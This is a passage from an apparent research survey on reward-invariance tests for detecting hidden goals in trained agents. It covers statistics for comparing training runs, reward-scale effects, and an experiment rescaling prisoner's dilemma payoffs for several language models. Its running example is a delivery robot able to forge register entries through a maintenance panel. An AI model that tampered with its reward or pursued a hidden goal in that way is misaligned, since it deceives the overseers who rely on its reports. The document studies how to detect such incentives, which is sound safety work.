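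A fixed preference for cooperation does not explain the results. Defecting always lowers a player's own penalty within a round, so such a preference should matter less as the penalties grow, and cooperation should fall. Instead, Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large. Partly random choice is not enough to explain the results either, because it would push cooperation toward 50% as the penalties shrink, and Gemini's cooperation rate never fell below 68%.

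Han and colleagues suggest three other explanations: models may represent fractions differently from whole numbers, their developers may have trained them differently, or they may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. A small check provides some evidence against the first explanation. Writing the same penalties with an extra decimal place moved Gemini's cooperation by about 1 point, while making them ten times larger moved it by about 10 points. The experiment clearly shows that the models failed, but it cannot establish the cause.

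### Comparing behavior

Comparing actions one by one can produce false alarms when several policies are equally good. If the corridor and the courtyard are tied, for instance, two robots trained on the same reward may settle on different routes. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents always break ties in the same order, but trained agents may not. A tester can instead compare the two policies' expected returns under the original reward, which are equal if the policies are tied. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does something similar for language model agents by comparing the end state, such as a booked meeting, and ignoring the wording and steps. This is lenient, since an agent can reach the same end state through steps that the tester would object to.

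MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a different basis for comparison. They measure how well the assumption that an agent is optimizing a utility function U predicts what it does. For a single choice among n actions, let π_β be the policy that takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The measure is

max over β of E[log π_β(action)] − log(1/n)

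where the average is over the agent's actual choices. It compares the best prediction that U allows with a uniform guess. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 and a guess scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

MacDermott and colleagues wanted the measure to be the same for U and aU + b, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Searching for the best β achieves this, since doubling U just halves the best β. If β were instead fixed at 1, with a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, doubling the utilities would improve the score of the prediction for the second mouse from −0.13 to −0.018.

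This invariance is a property of the measure, not the agent, so a high score does not show that an agent would pass a reward-invariance test. But the measure can help a tester compare policies before and after a reward change, because any change in the score comes from the agent's behavior, not the units of reward. For example, the Boltzmann-rational delivery robot took the corridor 79% of the time before its rewards doubled and 94% afterward, and its goal-directedness toward the office's reward rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

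The measure should not be the only comparison, though. Its value is the same when a is negative, so a policy that minimizes U scores as high as one that maximizes it. A robot that switched from always taking the corridor to always taking the courtyard would keep its score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple fix of making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. They also warn that the score can be misleadingly low if the agent pursues something the tester did not think to measure.

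Skill is another confounder, since an agent may do worse after a reward change because it learned less in the new training run, not because its goals differ. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly will not build the tallest tower, but it can still get a full score for goal-directedness if it fully uses the abilities it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with misaligned goals could behave well when that is useful to it, and examines the model's internal representations as well as its actions.

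### How many training runs

Two agents trained on the same reward can differ only because of the random numbers used in training. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times on each of two rewards. One measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward, and the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the two rewards. A few runs can also give similar results by chance. On two of the robot control tasks in *CRAX* (2026), three runs gave a tight estimate that the next 17 contradicted.

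*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs a reliable comparison takes. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. Testing each trained agent for longer does not remove the variation between runs.

These figures are for detecting a difference. To report a pass, a tester has to show that any difference is too small to matter. Finding no significant difference does not show this, because a test with too few runs rarely finds one. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend equivalence testing instead. The tester first fixes a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other,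 and the data have to reject both possibilities. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

In a made-up test, the tester measures how often the robot takes the corridor and sets a margin of 5 percentage points. In the table, a result also counts as a failure if the whole interval lies outside the margin. This rule is a natural addition to Knopov and Shvai's procedure.

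| 90% interval for the change | Result |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 points | Pass |
| +1 to +4 points | Pass, although there probably is a small change |
| +8 to +14 points | Fail |
| −4 to +12 points | Undecided |

An ordinary significance test would find no difference in the last row, and a careless tester would report a pass.

For an 80% chance of a pass when the true difference is zero, Knopov and Shvai's formula requires about

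n ≥ 17.13σ²/δ²

runs per group, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 0.05, a margin of 5 points takes 18 runs and a margin of 2 points takes 108. The formula is unreliable below five runs, so they advise using at least that many. They apply it to an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two training methods with two runs each. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other and the margin was 0.01, but the study could not certify that the methods were equivalent. With so few runs, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so. It would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the methods were identical.

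Dozens of training runs are usually too expensive for large language models. The tester can instead change a reward that the model reads at run time and sample one model thousands of times, but the result then applies only to that model.

### Tracing a failure to its source

A clear failure means some assumption was wrong. The agent may be of a different type, the tester may have changed the reward incorrectly, the training algorithm may be sensitive to the size of rewards, or the effective objective may contain a B. Further tests can narrow down the cause.

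A tester can repeat the test at several scales. Gross and colleagues note that applying the same transformation repeatedly produces a series of follow-up tests. By halving the reward repeatedly and then trying values in between, the tester can find the scale at which the agent switches. If the tester knows that options X and Y differ by 2 in R, a switch at a = 0.75 shows that they differ by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in B.

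If the tester suspects a particular term, such as the drift penalty, they can scale it along with the reward. If the behavior then stays the same, that term probably accounts for the failure. The tester can also change where they apply the scaling. If the agent fails when the reward is scaled before a certain stage but passes when it is scaled after that stage, the term causing the failure probably enters between those two points.

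Kenton and colleagues describe a more general method of cutting a causal link and checking whether the agent still responds. In their example, a mouse seeking cheese normally adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

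They use the same reasoning to question a proposed content recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. An earlier analysis concluded that this removes any incentive to change users' opinions. But if the user model learns from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. A system with no incentive to influence opinions would not adapt this way.

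To use the full method, the experimenter must be able to set every mechanism in the system and let the agent adapt after each change, which is feasible mainly in small simulations. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method has no definition of a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent or not depending on whether the person drawing the graph includes mechanism nodes.

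## Agents that fail without a misaligned incentive

When an agent fails a reward-invariance test, the first cause to check is the training algorithm. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the algorithm has to find that policy, and most algorithms contain fixed numbers that suit rewards of a certain size. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, rescaled the rewards in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. An agent trained with A2C, a standard algorithm, scored 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect play and 0 is random. With rewards 1,000 times as large it scored 0.002, and with rewards a thousandth of the size it scored 0.008. The agent would fail the test because it never learned to catch the ball, since it has no way to overwrite its reward and no rater to flatter.

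### Fixed numbers in the training algorithm

A2C is a policy gradient method. It computes the advantage of each action, which here means the action's return minus the agent's expected (average) return, not the best return. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, by an amount proportional to the advantage and to a fixed learning rate, so doubling the rewards doubles every adjustment.

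Suppose the delivery robot starts out taking each route half the time, so it expects a return of about 7.4. It takes the corridor with probability 1/(1 + e^−x), where x starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.1. One lucky courtyard run returns 9, an advantage of about 1.6. For a courtyard run, the update to x is the learning rate times the advantage times the current probability of the corridor, with a minus sign:

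x = 0 − 0.1 × 1.6 × 0.5 = −0.08

The corridor's probability falls from 50% to 48%, and later runs in which the gate is shut push it back up. With rewards 1,000 times as large, x falls to −80 and the robot practically never takes the corridor again. Later failures at the gate cannot undo this, because each correction is proportional to the corridor's probability, which is now almost zero. With rewards a thousandth of the original size, the lucky run moves the probability by 0.002 percentage points, and the robot runs out of training time before it prefers either route. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and tiny ones make them vanish.

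Many optimizers divide each update by the typical size of recent ones, which cancels much of this effect. But other fixed numbers remain, such as the cap that many training programs put on the size of an update (gradient clipping). Suppose the cap is 0.5, an ordinary run produces an update of 0.2, and a rare run produces one of 2. Clipping reduces the rare run's update to 0.5, which is 2.5 times the ordinary one. Doubling the rewards raises the updates to 0.4 and 4, and clipping reduces the larger one to 0.5, which is 1.25 times the ordinary one. Doubling the rewards therefore changes how much the agent learns from the rare run relative to the ordinary one, as well as how fast it learns.

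A fixed bonus for random behavior can make an agent fail the test when rewards are small, even if the training algorithm is perfect, because the bonus does not shrink with the rewards. If the robot's entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01, its best policy takes the corridor on practically every run under the original rewards. When the rewards are divided by 1,000, the corridor's lead shrinks from 1.35 to 0.00135, and the best policy takes it on only 53% of runs.

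How much reward scale matters depends on the task and the algorithm. Luo also trained A2C on simplified versions of two Atari games. Dividing the rewards by 10 made almost no difference in Breakout, but in Freeway the agent earned less than 1% of what it had earned with the original rewards, after correcting for the smaller scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm. One training method, DDQN, stopped working on larger problems until the researchers divided the reward by the problem size, while another, PPO, gained very little from rescaling. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing reward scaling from a robot-control algorithm lowered the average score from 848 to 715 on one pole-swinging task but left it at 999 on a pole-balancing task.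 Henderson and colleagues had already reported large and inconsistent effects of reward scale in 2018. A tester therefore cannot assume that an algorithm is as sensitive on one task as it is on another.

### Starting values

Potential shaping avoids the problem of scale, but it can still cause an honest agent to fail. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for every state and action, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose all the estimates start at Q₀. The first time the agent takes an action and receives a reward R, the update moves that action's estimate toward R + γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

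R > (1 − γ)Q₀

When trying an action raises the agent's estimate of its value, that action looks better than the untried ones, so the agent repeats it. If the estimate falls, the agent tries something else. Adding a constant to every reward can turn a fall into a rise, which changes how the agent explores even though the best policy is the same.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a grid where the only reward was 1 for reaching the far corner. They added potential-based shaping that used the distance to the goal, then shifted the potential by a constant, which adds a fixed amount b to the reward of every step except the last. They used a discount γ of 0.95 and starting Q-values Q₀ of −1, 0 and 1, for which (1 − γ)Q₀ is −0.05, 0 and 0.05. For each starting value, the agent learned the best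 policy within 250,000 steps only when b equaled (1 − γ)Q₀.

Neural networks showed similar effects. In a pole-balancing task, agents with a shift of zero or less learned faster than agents without shaping, but performance stayed close to zero with every positive shift that Müller and Kudenko tried. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the shifts produced agents that reliably reached the top. A tester who compared two of these agents could easily mistake slow learning for a different goal.

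For a learner that stores its estimates in a table, the tester can remove the effect exactly. By Wiewiora's result, shaping acts like adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates, so the tester can subtract Φ(s) from them in advance. For scaling, the tester can multiply both the rewards and the starting estimates by c. Each update is a weighted sum of rewards and old estimates, so every later estimate is also exactly c times what it would have been, and the same action still has the highest estimate. If the agent explores by acting at random on a fixed share of steps, and both training runs use the same random numbers, it takes exactly the same actions in both. These fixes don't work for neural networks, because their starting estimates are hard to set individually.

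### Large constant offsets

Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 such tasks with simulated robots. They trained agents with four widely used algorithms, ten runs each, and subtracted the 100 before comparing results. Performance fell in almost every combination of task and algorithm. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the four algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over a random policy. On Ant, a four-legged robot, two of the four did worse than random.

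With a discount of 0.99, adding 100 to every reward raises the value of every state by 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000. The neural network has to learn this increase separately for each state, although only the differences between states help the agent choose. A 1% error in learning the increase is 100, which can hide those differences.

The standard remedy is reward centering, which *Reward Centering* (2024) introduced. The algorithm keeps a running estimate R̄ of the average reward per step and subtracts it from each reward. Learning then depends on the error

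R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S)

where V is the estimated value of a state. If every reward rises by 100, R̄ soon rises by 100 too, and the error returns to what it was. Wan and colleagues found that centering completely removed the harm from the offset. It does not correct for scale, however, and performance still declined when the discount was very close to 1. Centering also cannot help in tasks that end, because a constant there changes the task itself.

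### What normalization corrects

Dividing by the spread of the returns, as well as subtracting their average, corrects for scale. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* proves that this makes a basic policy gradient method invariant to both kinds of change. Suppose scaling and shifting the rewards turns each return G into cG + B. The mean μ becomes cμ + B and the standard deviation σ becomes cσ, so the normalized return is

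(cG + B − cμ − B) / (cσ) = (G − μ) / σ

which is the same as before. The constant B must be the same for every run, so the proof covers a shift in the rewards only if all runs have the same length.

In practice, an algorithm estimates μ and σ from a limited batch of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this changes the direction of the update and adds noise when batches are small. Many algorithms use running averages instead, but *K-Score* (2026) points out that these cause problems when rewards change during learning. If a tester doubles the reward partway through training, the agent makes updates up to twice as large as intended until the running estimate of σ adjusts, and these larger updates could push it into a different policy.

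Another method, PopArt, normalizes the targets of the network that predicts returns and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same. In Luo's experiment with Catch, adding PopArt to A2C raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 when the rewards were 1,000 times as large. When the rewards were a thousandth of their original size, the score stayed near zero. A fixed entropy bonus would produce this difference, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

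Luo's main subject was Disco103, a learning rule that a computer search discovered and that keeps an internal memory of its past updates. On Catch, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at every reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000 times the usual size. When Luo erased the memory after each update, it reached 0.8 only at scales of 1 and above. Luo then trained new agents at a scale of 0.001, starting them with the memory from an earlier agent. When that memory came from an agent trained at the same scale and was held fixed, the score was 0.93. When it came from an agent trained at a scale of 1,000, the score was 0.02 with the memory fixed and 0.53 when the memory could change during training. Testers who continue training from an old policy risk a similar failure, because any statistics the algorithm has saved may suit the old rewards.

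Developers of language models often normalize rewards within a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and commonly divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Doubling all four rewards or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the advantages. But rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 also give the same advantages, so a trivial difference, or noise in the grader, can influence training as much as a large difference.

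Normalization can also make the test useless. If the program normalizes the reward and then adds a separate incentive, scaling the reward does not change the total, so the model passes whatever the separate incentive is. Reversing the sign of the reward would not reveal the problem, because normalization keeps the sign and the model would respond as expected. A better check is to add a known incentive of fixed size where the tester suspects a real one, and see whether the test detects it.

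The order of the stages matters in the same way for the delivery robot. If software normalizes the office's rewards before they reach the register, doubling them does not make an honest delivery more attractive than a forged entry. If the software instead normalizes what it reads from the register, an honest delivery with a doubled reward is still more attractive than a forged entry, so the test works.

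A tester who suspects the algorithm can also train a second robot with the maintenance panel locked and apply the same reward change. If the second robot's behavior changes as much as the first's, the algorithm is probably responsible. If only the first robot's behavior changes, access to the panel is the better explanation.

### Rescaled payoffs without training

Han and colleagues changed only the numbers in a prompt in their payoff-scaling experiment, so learning rates and starting values cannot explain why the language models failed. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study involving some of the same researchers, multiplied the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10 for three models in English and Vietnamese, and reported that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs. Han and colleagues tested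 Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each of these models cooperated at each scale. Each entry covers 200 games of ten rounds.

| Scale | Largest penalty shown | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |
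| 0.25 | 2.5 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 85.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 87.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 40.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 41.1 | 86.5 |

A perfectly invariant model would have the same figure in every row, apart from noise. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is smallest for Claude (8 points) and largest for Grok (64). Han and colleagues ran one permutation test that shuffled scale labels across all games and a stricter one that shuffled them only within matched sets of ten games, one at each scale. In the stricter test, few of the 10,000 shuffles produced a gap as large as the observed one for Claude (p = 0.0019), and none did for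 any other model.

The average cooperation rate across models hides much of this. It moved by only 15 points, because some models cooperated more as the penalties grew and others less. The size of the change also varied by language. Over the ten scales, Grok's cooperation rate moved by 86 points in English and 38 in Chinese, and Qwen's by 16 in English and 8 in French. Every model moved most in English except Claude, which moved most in French. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximize its reward, so differences between languages may come from the wording. But each language's wording was the same at every scale, so it does not undermine comparisons within a language.

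The effect appeared in the first round, before either player had seen the other move. Grok's first-round cooperation differed by 76 points across scales, Gemini's by 37 and GPT's by 31. These gaps come from fewer decisions, so noise inflates them more. All five models tended to repeat their own previous move more than they reacted to the other player's, so a different first move could affect the rest of the game.

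Some of the changes are hard to explain by the size of the penalties. In English, French and Vietnamese, Grok cooperated on 98% to 100% of decisions at scales 10 and 1,000, but on 62% to 72% at scale 100. If an agent had a separate incentive of fixed size, growing penalties should push a single choice steadily in one direction. The dip at scale 100 suggests that the particular numbers in the prompt affect Grok's decisions, although play over ten rounds is more complicated than a single choice.

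### A character line that works in reverse

As further evidence, the next table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated when a line in the prompt described the player as cooperative than when it described the player as selfish.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
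| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

For Claude and Gemini, the effect reversed between scale 0.1, where the largest penalty was 1, and scale 0.25, where it was 2.5. Raising the penalties by another factor of 4,000 never reversed it again. For GPT, the effect at larger penalties is too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen and Grok responded to the line in the unexpected direction at every scale. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the story, a criminal interrogation, leaves unclear whether "cooperative" means loyal to the other suspect or helpful to the police.

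This reversal is also hard to explain with the aR + B account, in which the character line would contribute to B. Larger penalties could make B matter less, but they would not change its sign. A model with one stable hidden goal would not obviously behave this way either. Han and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and they point out that their main experiment does not separate the size of a number from how it is written in the prompt.

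### What the failures show

The failures are evidence that these models do not consistently maximize the stated payoff, but they are not specific evidence of a hidden goal. The models could also have failed because of the character line that the researchers put in the prompt, or because they have difficulty with fractions.

When nearly every model fails a test, a failure is also weak evidence that any one model has a hidden goal. All five models failed, as did a sixth that Han and colleagues reported separately. Suppose that every model with a hidden goal fails, along with 95% of models without one. A failure then multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%.

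People also respond to stakes, and nobody takes this as a sign of a hidden goal. In the experiments Han and colleagues review, the effects are usually modest. As the stakes rise, contributions to a shared fund barely change, people give away a slightly smaller share of the money, and they reject fewer offers when the stakes are high. For a given game, the effects tend to go in the same direction across studies, and they appear when the stakes are large compared with people's income. The models' behavior shifted in different directions, and much of the change came at the smallest scales, where a person would hardly notice the difference. Han and colleagues therefore doubt that the models are simply imitating people.

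The comparison is imperfect because the human experiments changed real amounts of money. A person can respond to that change and still be consistent, since the theorem on scaling concerns utility, and a second million dollars may be worth less to them than the first. The same could be true of a model. If it treated the penalties in the interrogation story as years in prison, then at scale 1,000 it was choosing among sentences of 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 years. These are all life sentences, so multiplying the penalties would have changed the game by making the outcomes nearly equivalent.

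### Controls for number, wording and stakes

A tester can tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of the prompt at a time. The first two comparisons in the table add to the published designs, and the others follow suggestions by Han and colleagues.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "10 dollars" and "1,000 cents" | The number and its unit | The stakes |
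| "10 cents" and "10 dollars" | The stakes | The number |
| "10", "10.00" and "ten" | The written form of the number | The number and the stakes |
| Prompts with and without the story or character line, at every scale | The text that does not scale | The payoffs |
| A model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions | The later training | The prompt |

If a model plays differently for 1,000 cents than for 10 dollars, it can't be responding to the outcome, which is the same in both cases, so the tester should look at how it handles numbers. If the model responds only when the actual stakes change, it may value money unevenly, as people do, or have a separate incentive of fixed size. The possibility of a fixed incentive would be a reason to search for the scale at which the model's choice switches. If the scale effect disappears once the tester removes the story, that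 incentive probably came from the story.

Researchers have so far tried only a few of these controls. Han and colleagues' check with an extra decimal place covered one model and did not include number words or scientific notation. They also propose a version of the game with no numbers, in which the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. This would show how a model plays when there is no scale to respond to. Their study cost less than $160, including failed runs, so cost should not prevent a tester from running most of these controls before looking for a hidden goal.

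## Constant bonuses and control over when a task ends

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, though it can disturb training. When a task can end, the total amount added depends on how many steps the agent takes. If the agent has some control over how long a run lasts, the constant can change the best policy.

### A bonus that reverses a choice

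Suppose an agent can finish a task in 2 steps for 10 points or in 10 steps for 8 points, with no discounting. The quick run is better. If a tester adds a bonus c to every step, the quick run returns 10 + 2c and the slow run 8 + 10c. The two are equal when

c = (10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = 0.25

and any larger bonus makes the slow run better.

| Bonus per step | Return of the quick run | Return of the slow run |
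|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 13 |

With discounting, a bonus of c per step adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the value of a run of T steps. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the points arrive on the last step, the quick run is worth 9 without the bonus and the slow run about 3.1. The slow run becomes worth more only if the bonus is more than 1.28 per step.

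A penalty can also change behavior, in the opposite direction from a bonus. Designers often subtract a little from the reward at every step to make an agent hurry. The delivery robot's corridor takes three steps and its courtyard two, so a penalty of p per step lowers the corridor's discounted return by 2.71p and the courtyard's by 1.9p. If p is above 1.67, the courtyard becomes the better route, and even a robot without misaligned incentives will start taking it despite the risk at the gate.

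### What potential shaping leaves behind

Potential shaping is harmless in endless runs because its leftover term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows. In a run that stops after T steps, the term remains, and the agent's actions can affect both the final state and when the agent reaches it.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of 0, shaping makes the first ending worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the second ending, even though its original reward is 0.

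The constant bonus is an example of the same problem. It is equivalent to shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, which leaves a term of −γᵀc/(1 − γ) in the return when the run ends at step T. If c is positive, this term is a loss that shrinks as T grows, so the agent does better by delaying the end.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the run ends. The last shaping reward is then −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels the leftover from earlier steps. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, as he had once suggested, only moves the leftover one step back. The remedy also has to cover runs that a time limit cuts off, where any state can be the last. A state that ends one run can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Bahrpeyma adds that designers who learn the potential from data must impose this condition explicitly, because learning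 does not guarantee it.

For a constant bonus of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the remedy raises the bonus on the last step from 1 to 10, as if the bonus continued forever after the run ended. Every run then gains exactly 10 in total discounted reward, however long it lasts.

The remedy has drawbacks, though, mostly for learning. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* that if only the goal has a reward, every run that misses it ends up with the same return, however close it came, so the shaping gives no lasting guidance. They keep the nonzero potentials for a learner that explores, and train a second learner on the same experience with the original rewards.

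Setting the potential to zero when a run ends can also make a bad ending look good in the short term. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), a robot has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. The potentials are negative until the run ends, so breaking a decoration, which ends the run, earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. Shaping adds the same amount to every run from the same start, so the robot gains nothing overall, but this reward could mislead a learner that has seen only a few runs.

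Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a related correction, which gives an exploration bonus as usual and subtracts the total on the last step. Their agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In two of three settings, the agent with this correction never learned the task, and its runs averaged about 635 steps. Agents with no exploration bonus failed in the same two settings. Forbes and colleagues expected the correction to cause problems because an agent can learn from the large negative reward at the end that late states, including those near the goal, are bad. When they subtracted the average bonus from each step before applying the correction, the agent learned the task in all three settings and took about 52 steps in the two where it had failed.

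### Agents that stall and agents that quit

Imitation learning offers the clearest evidence that a constant matters in practice. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a program called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. The agent gets a higher reward the more its steps look like the expert's. If D is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert, one common reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. The agent gets no further reward once a run ends, so each extra step raises its total under the first formula and lowers it under the second.

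In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much of an agent's apparent skill can come from the sign of its reward alone. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop without falling over, using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step. The agent saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward whatever it did, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright. On robot-arm tasks where the agent should finish quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

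Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, work out when stalling pays. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for each expert action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one and collect

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

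This is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more, and most designers use discounts well above that. Always-negative rewards have the opposite fault. In one of the tasks tested, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the run even if the red door is still closed. Agents with negative rewards settled on poor policies in tasks like this, where a run can end without success.

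Jena and colleagues prefer the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. With a perfect discriminator, a wrong action then brings a penalty of R, and the agent never gains by stalling. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that this reward is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily detects an unskilled agent, so agents often learn to end the run early. The proof assumes a balance between positive and negative rewards that may not hold in real training.

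Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect in *DERAIL* with two tiny tasks. In both, the agent can move between two states for up to 10 steps or enter a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should quit. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random in EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. All three trained on optimal demonstrations. A developer who tested an implementation only on the task that suited it would have concluded that it had learned from the expert.

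### Why comparisons leave the constant open

Freire and colleagues also tried a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short segments of behavior. On the EarlyTerm tasks, it matched the expert in some training runs and did no better than random in others. All the segments had the same length and therefore the same total reward, so the method learned nothing from the comparisons, and the agent's behavior depended on the learned reward's random initialization.

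Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain the general problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The usual method assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two segments' total rewards. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds 3c to the total of each three-step segment, which leaves the difference unchanged. The data therefore fit every value of c equally well, including values that reverse the task. For example, an agent that loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal should hurry. Adding 2 to every step turns that penalty into a bonus, so the agent should avoid the goal forever.

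An absorbing state can determine the constant c that is added to the reward at each real step. The agent enters this imaginary state when the run ends and never leaves it, and the reward there is fixed at zero. If a run ends after one real step, two steps in the absorbing state complete a three-step segment. Adding c raises that segment's total reward by c and the total for a segment of three real steps by 3c, so comparing the two provides evidence about c.

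Knox and colleagues tested this with people's choices between pairs of segments from a task where a vehicle has to reach a destination on a grid. On their scale, the best policy scores 1 and random behavior scores 0. When they left out the pairs that contained early endings, the usual method scored −12.7. They also tested a model in which raters judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behavior. These judgments change when a constant changes which behavior is best. Without the early endings, this model scored 0.999. It also predicted people's actual choices better than the usual method did.

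As Knox and colleagues acknowledge, using an absorbing state assumes that raters value the time after a task at zero. They may value it differently if, for instance, finishing frees the robot for other useful work. Other developers deal with the constant by normalizing the learned rewards or forcing all runs to the same length. These methods also affect the agent's incentive to prolong or end a run, though developers usually don't choose that effect deliberately.

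For a language model, adding a constant to the reward for each whole response is harmless, but adding a bonus c for each token is not, because the model controls when its response ends. Under a drift penalty with weight β, the per-token bonus multiplies the best policy's probability of a response with n tokens by exp(nc/β), before rescaling. With c = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the bonus makes a response 200 tokens longer than another e², or about 7.4, times as probable relative to the shorter one as it would be without the bonus.

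### Turning the constant into a test

A constant per-step bonus preserves the best policy if it continues after the run ends or if the last step adds an equivalent lump sum, so a tester can then use it in an ordinary reward-invariance test. Without discounting, a time limit makes the lump sum easy to set. If the limit is 10 steps, an agent that finishes in 2 receives the other 8 bonuses at once.

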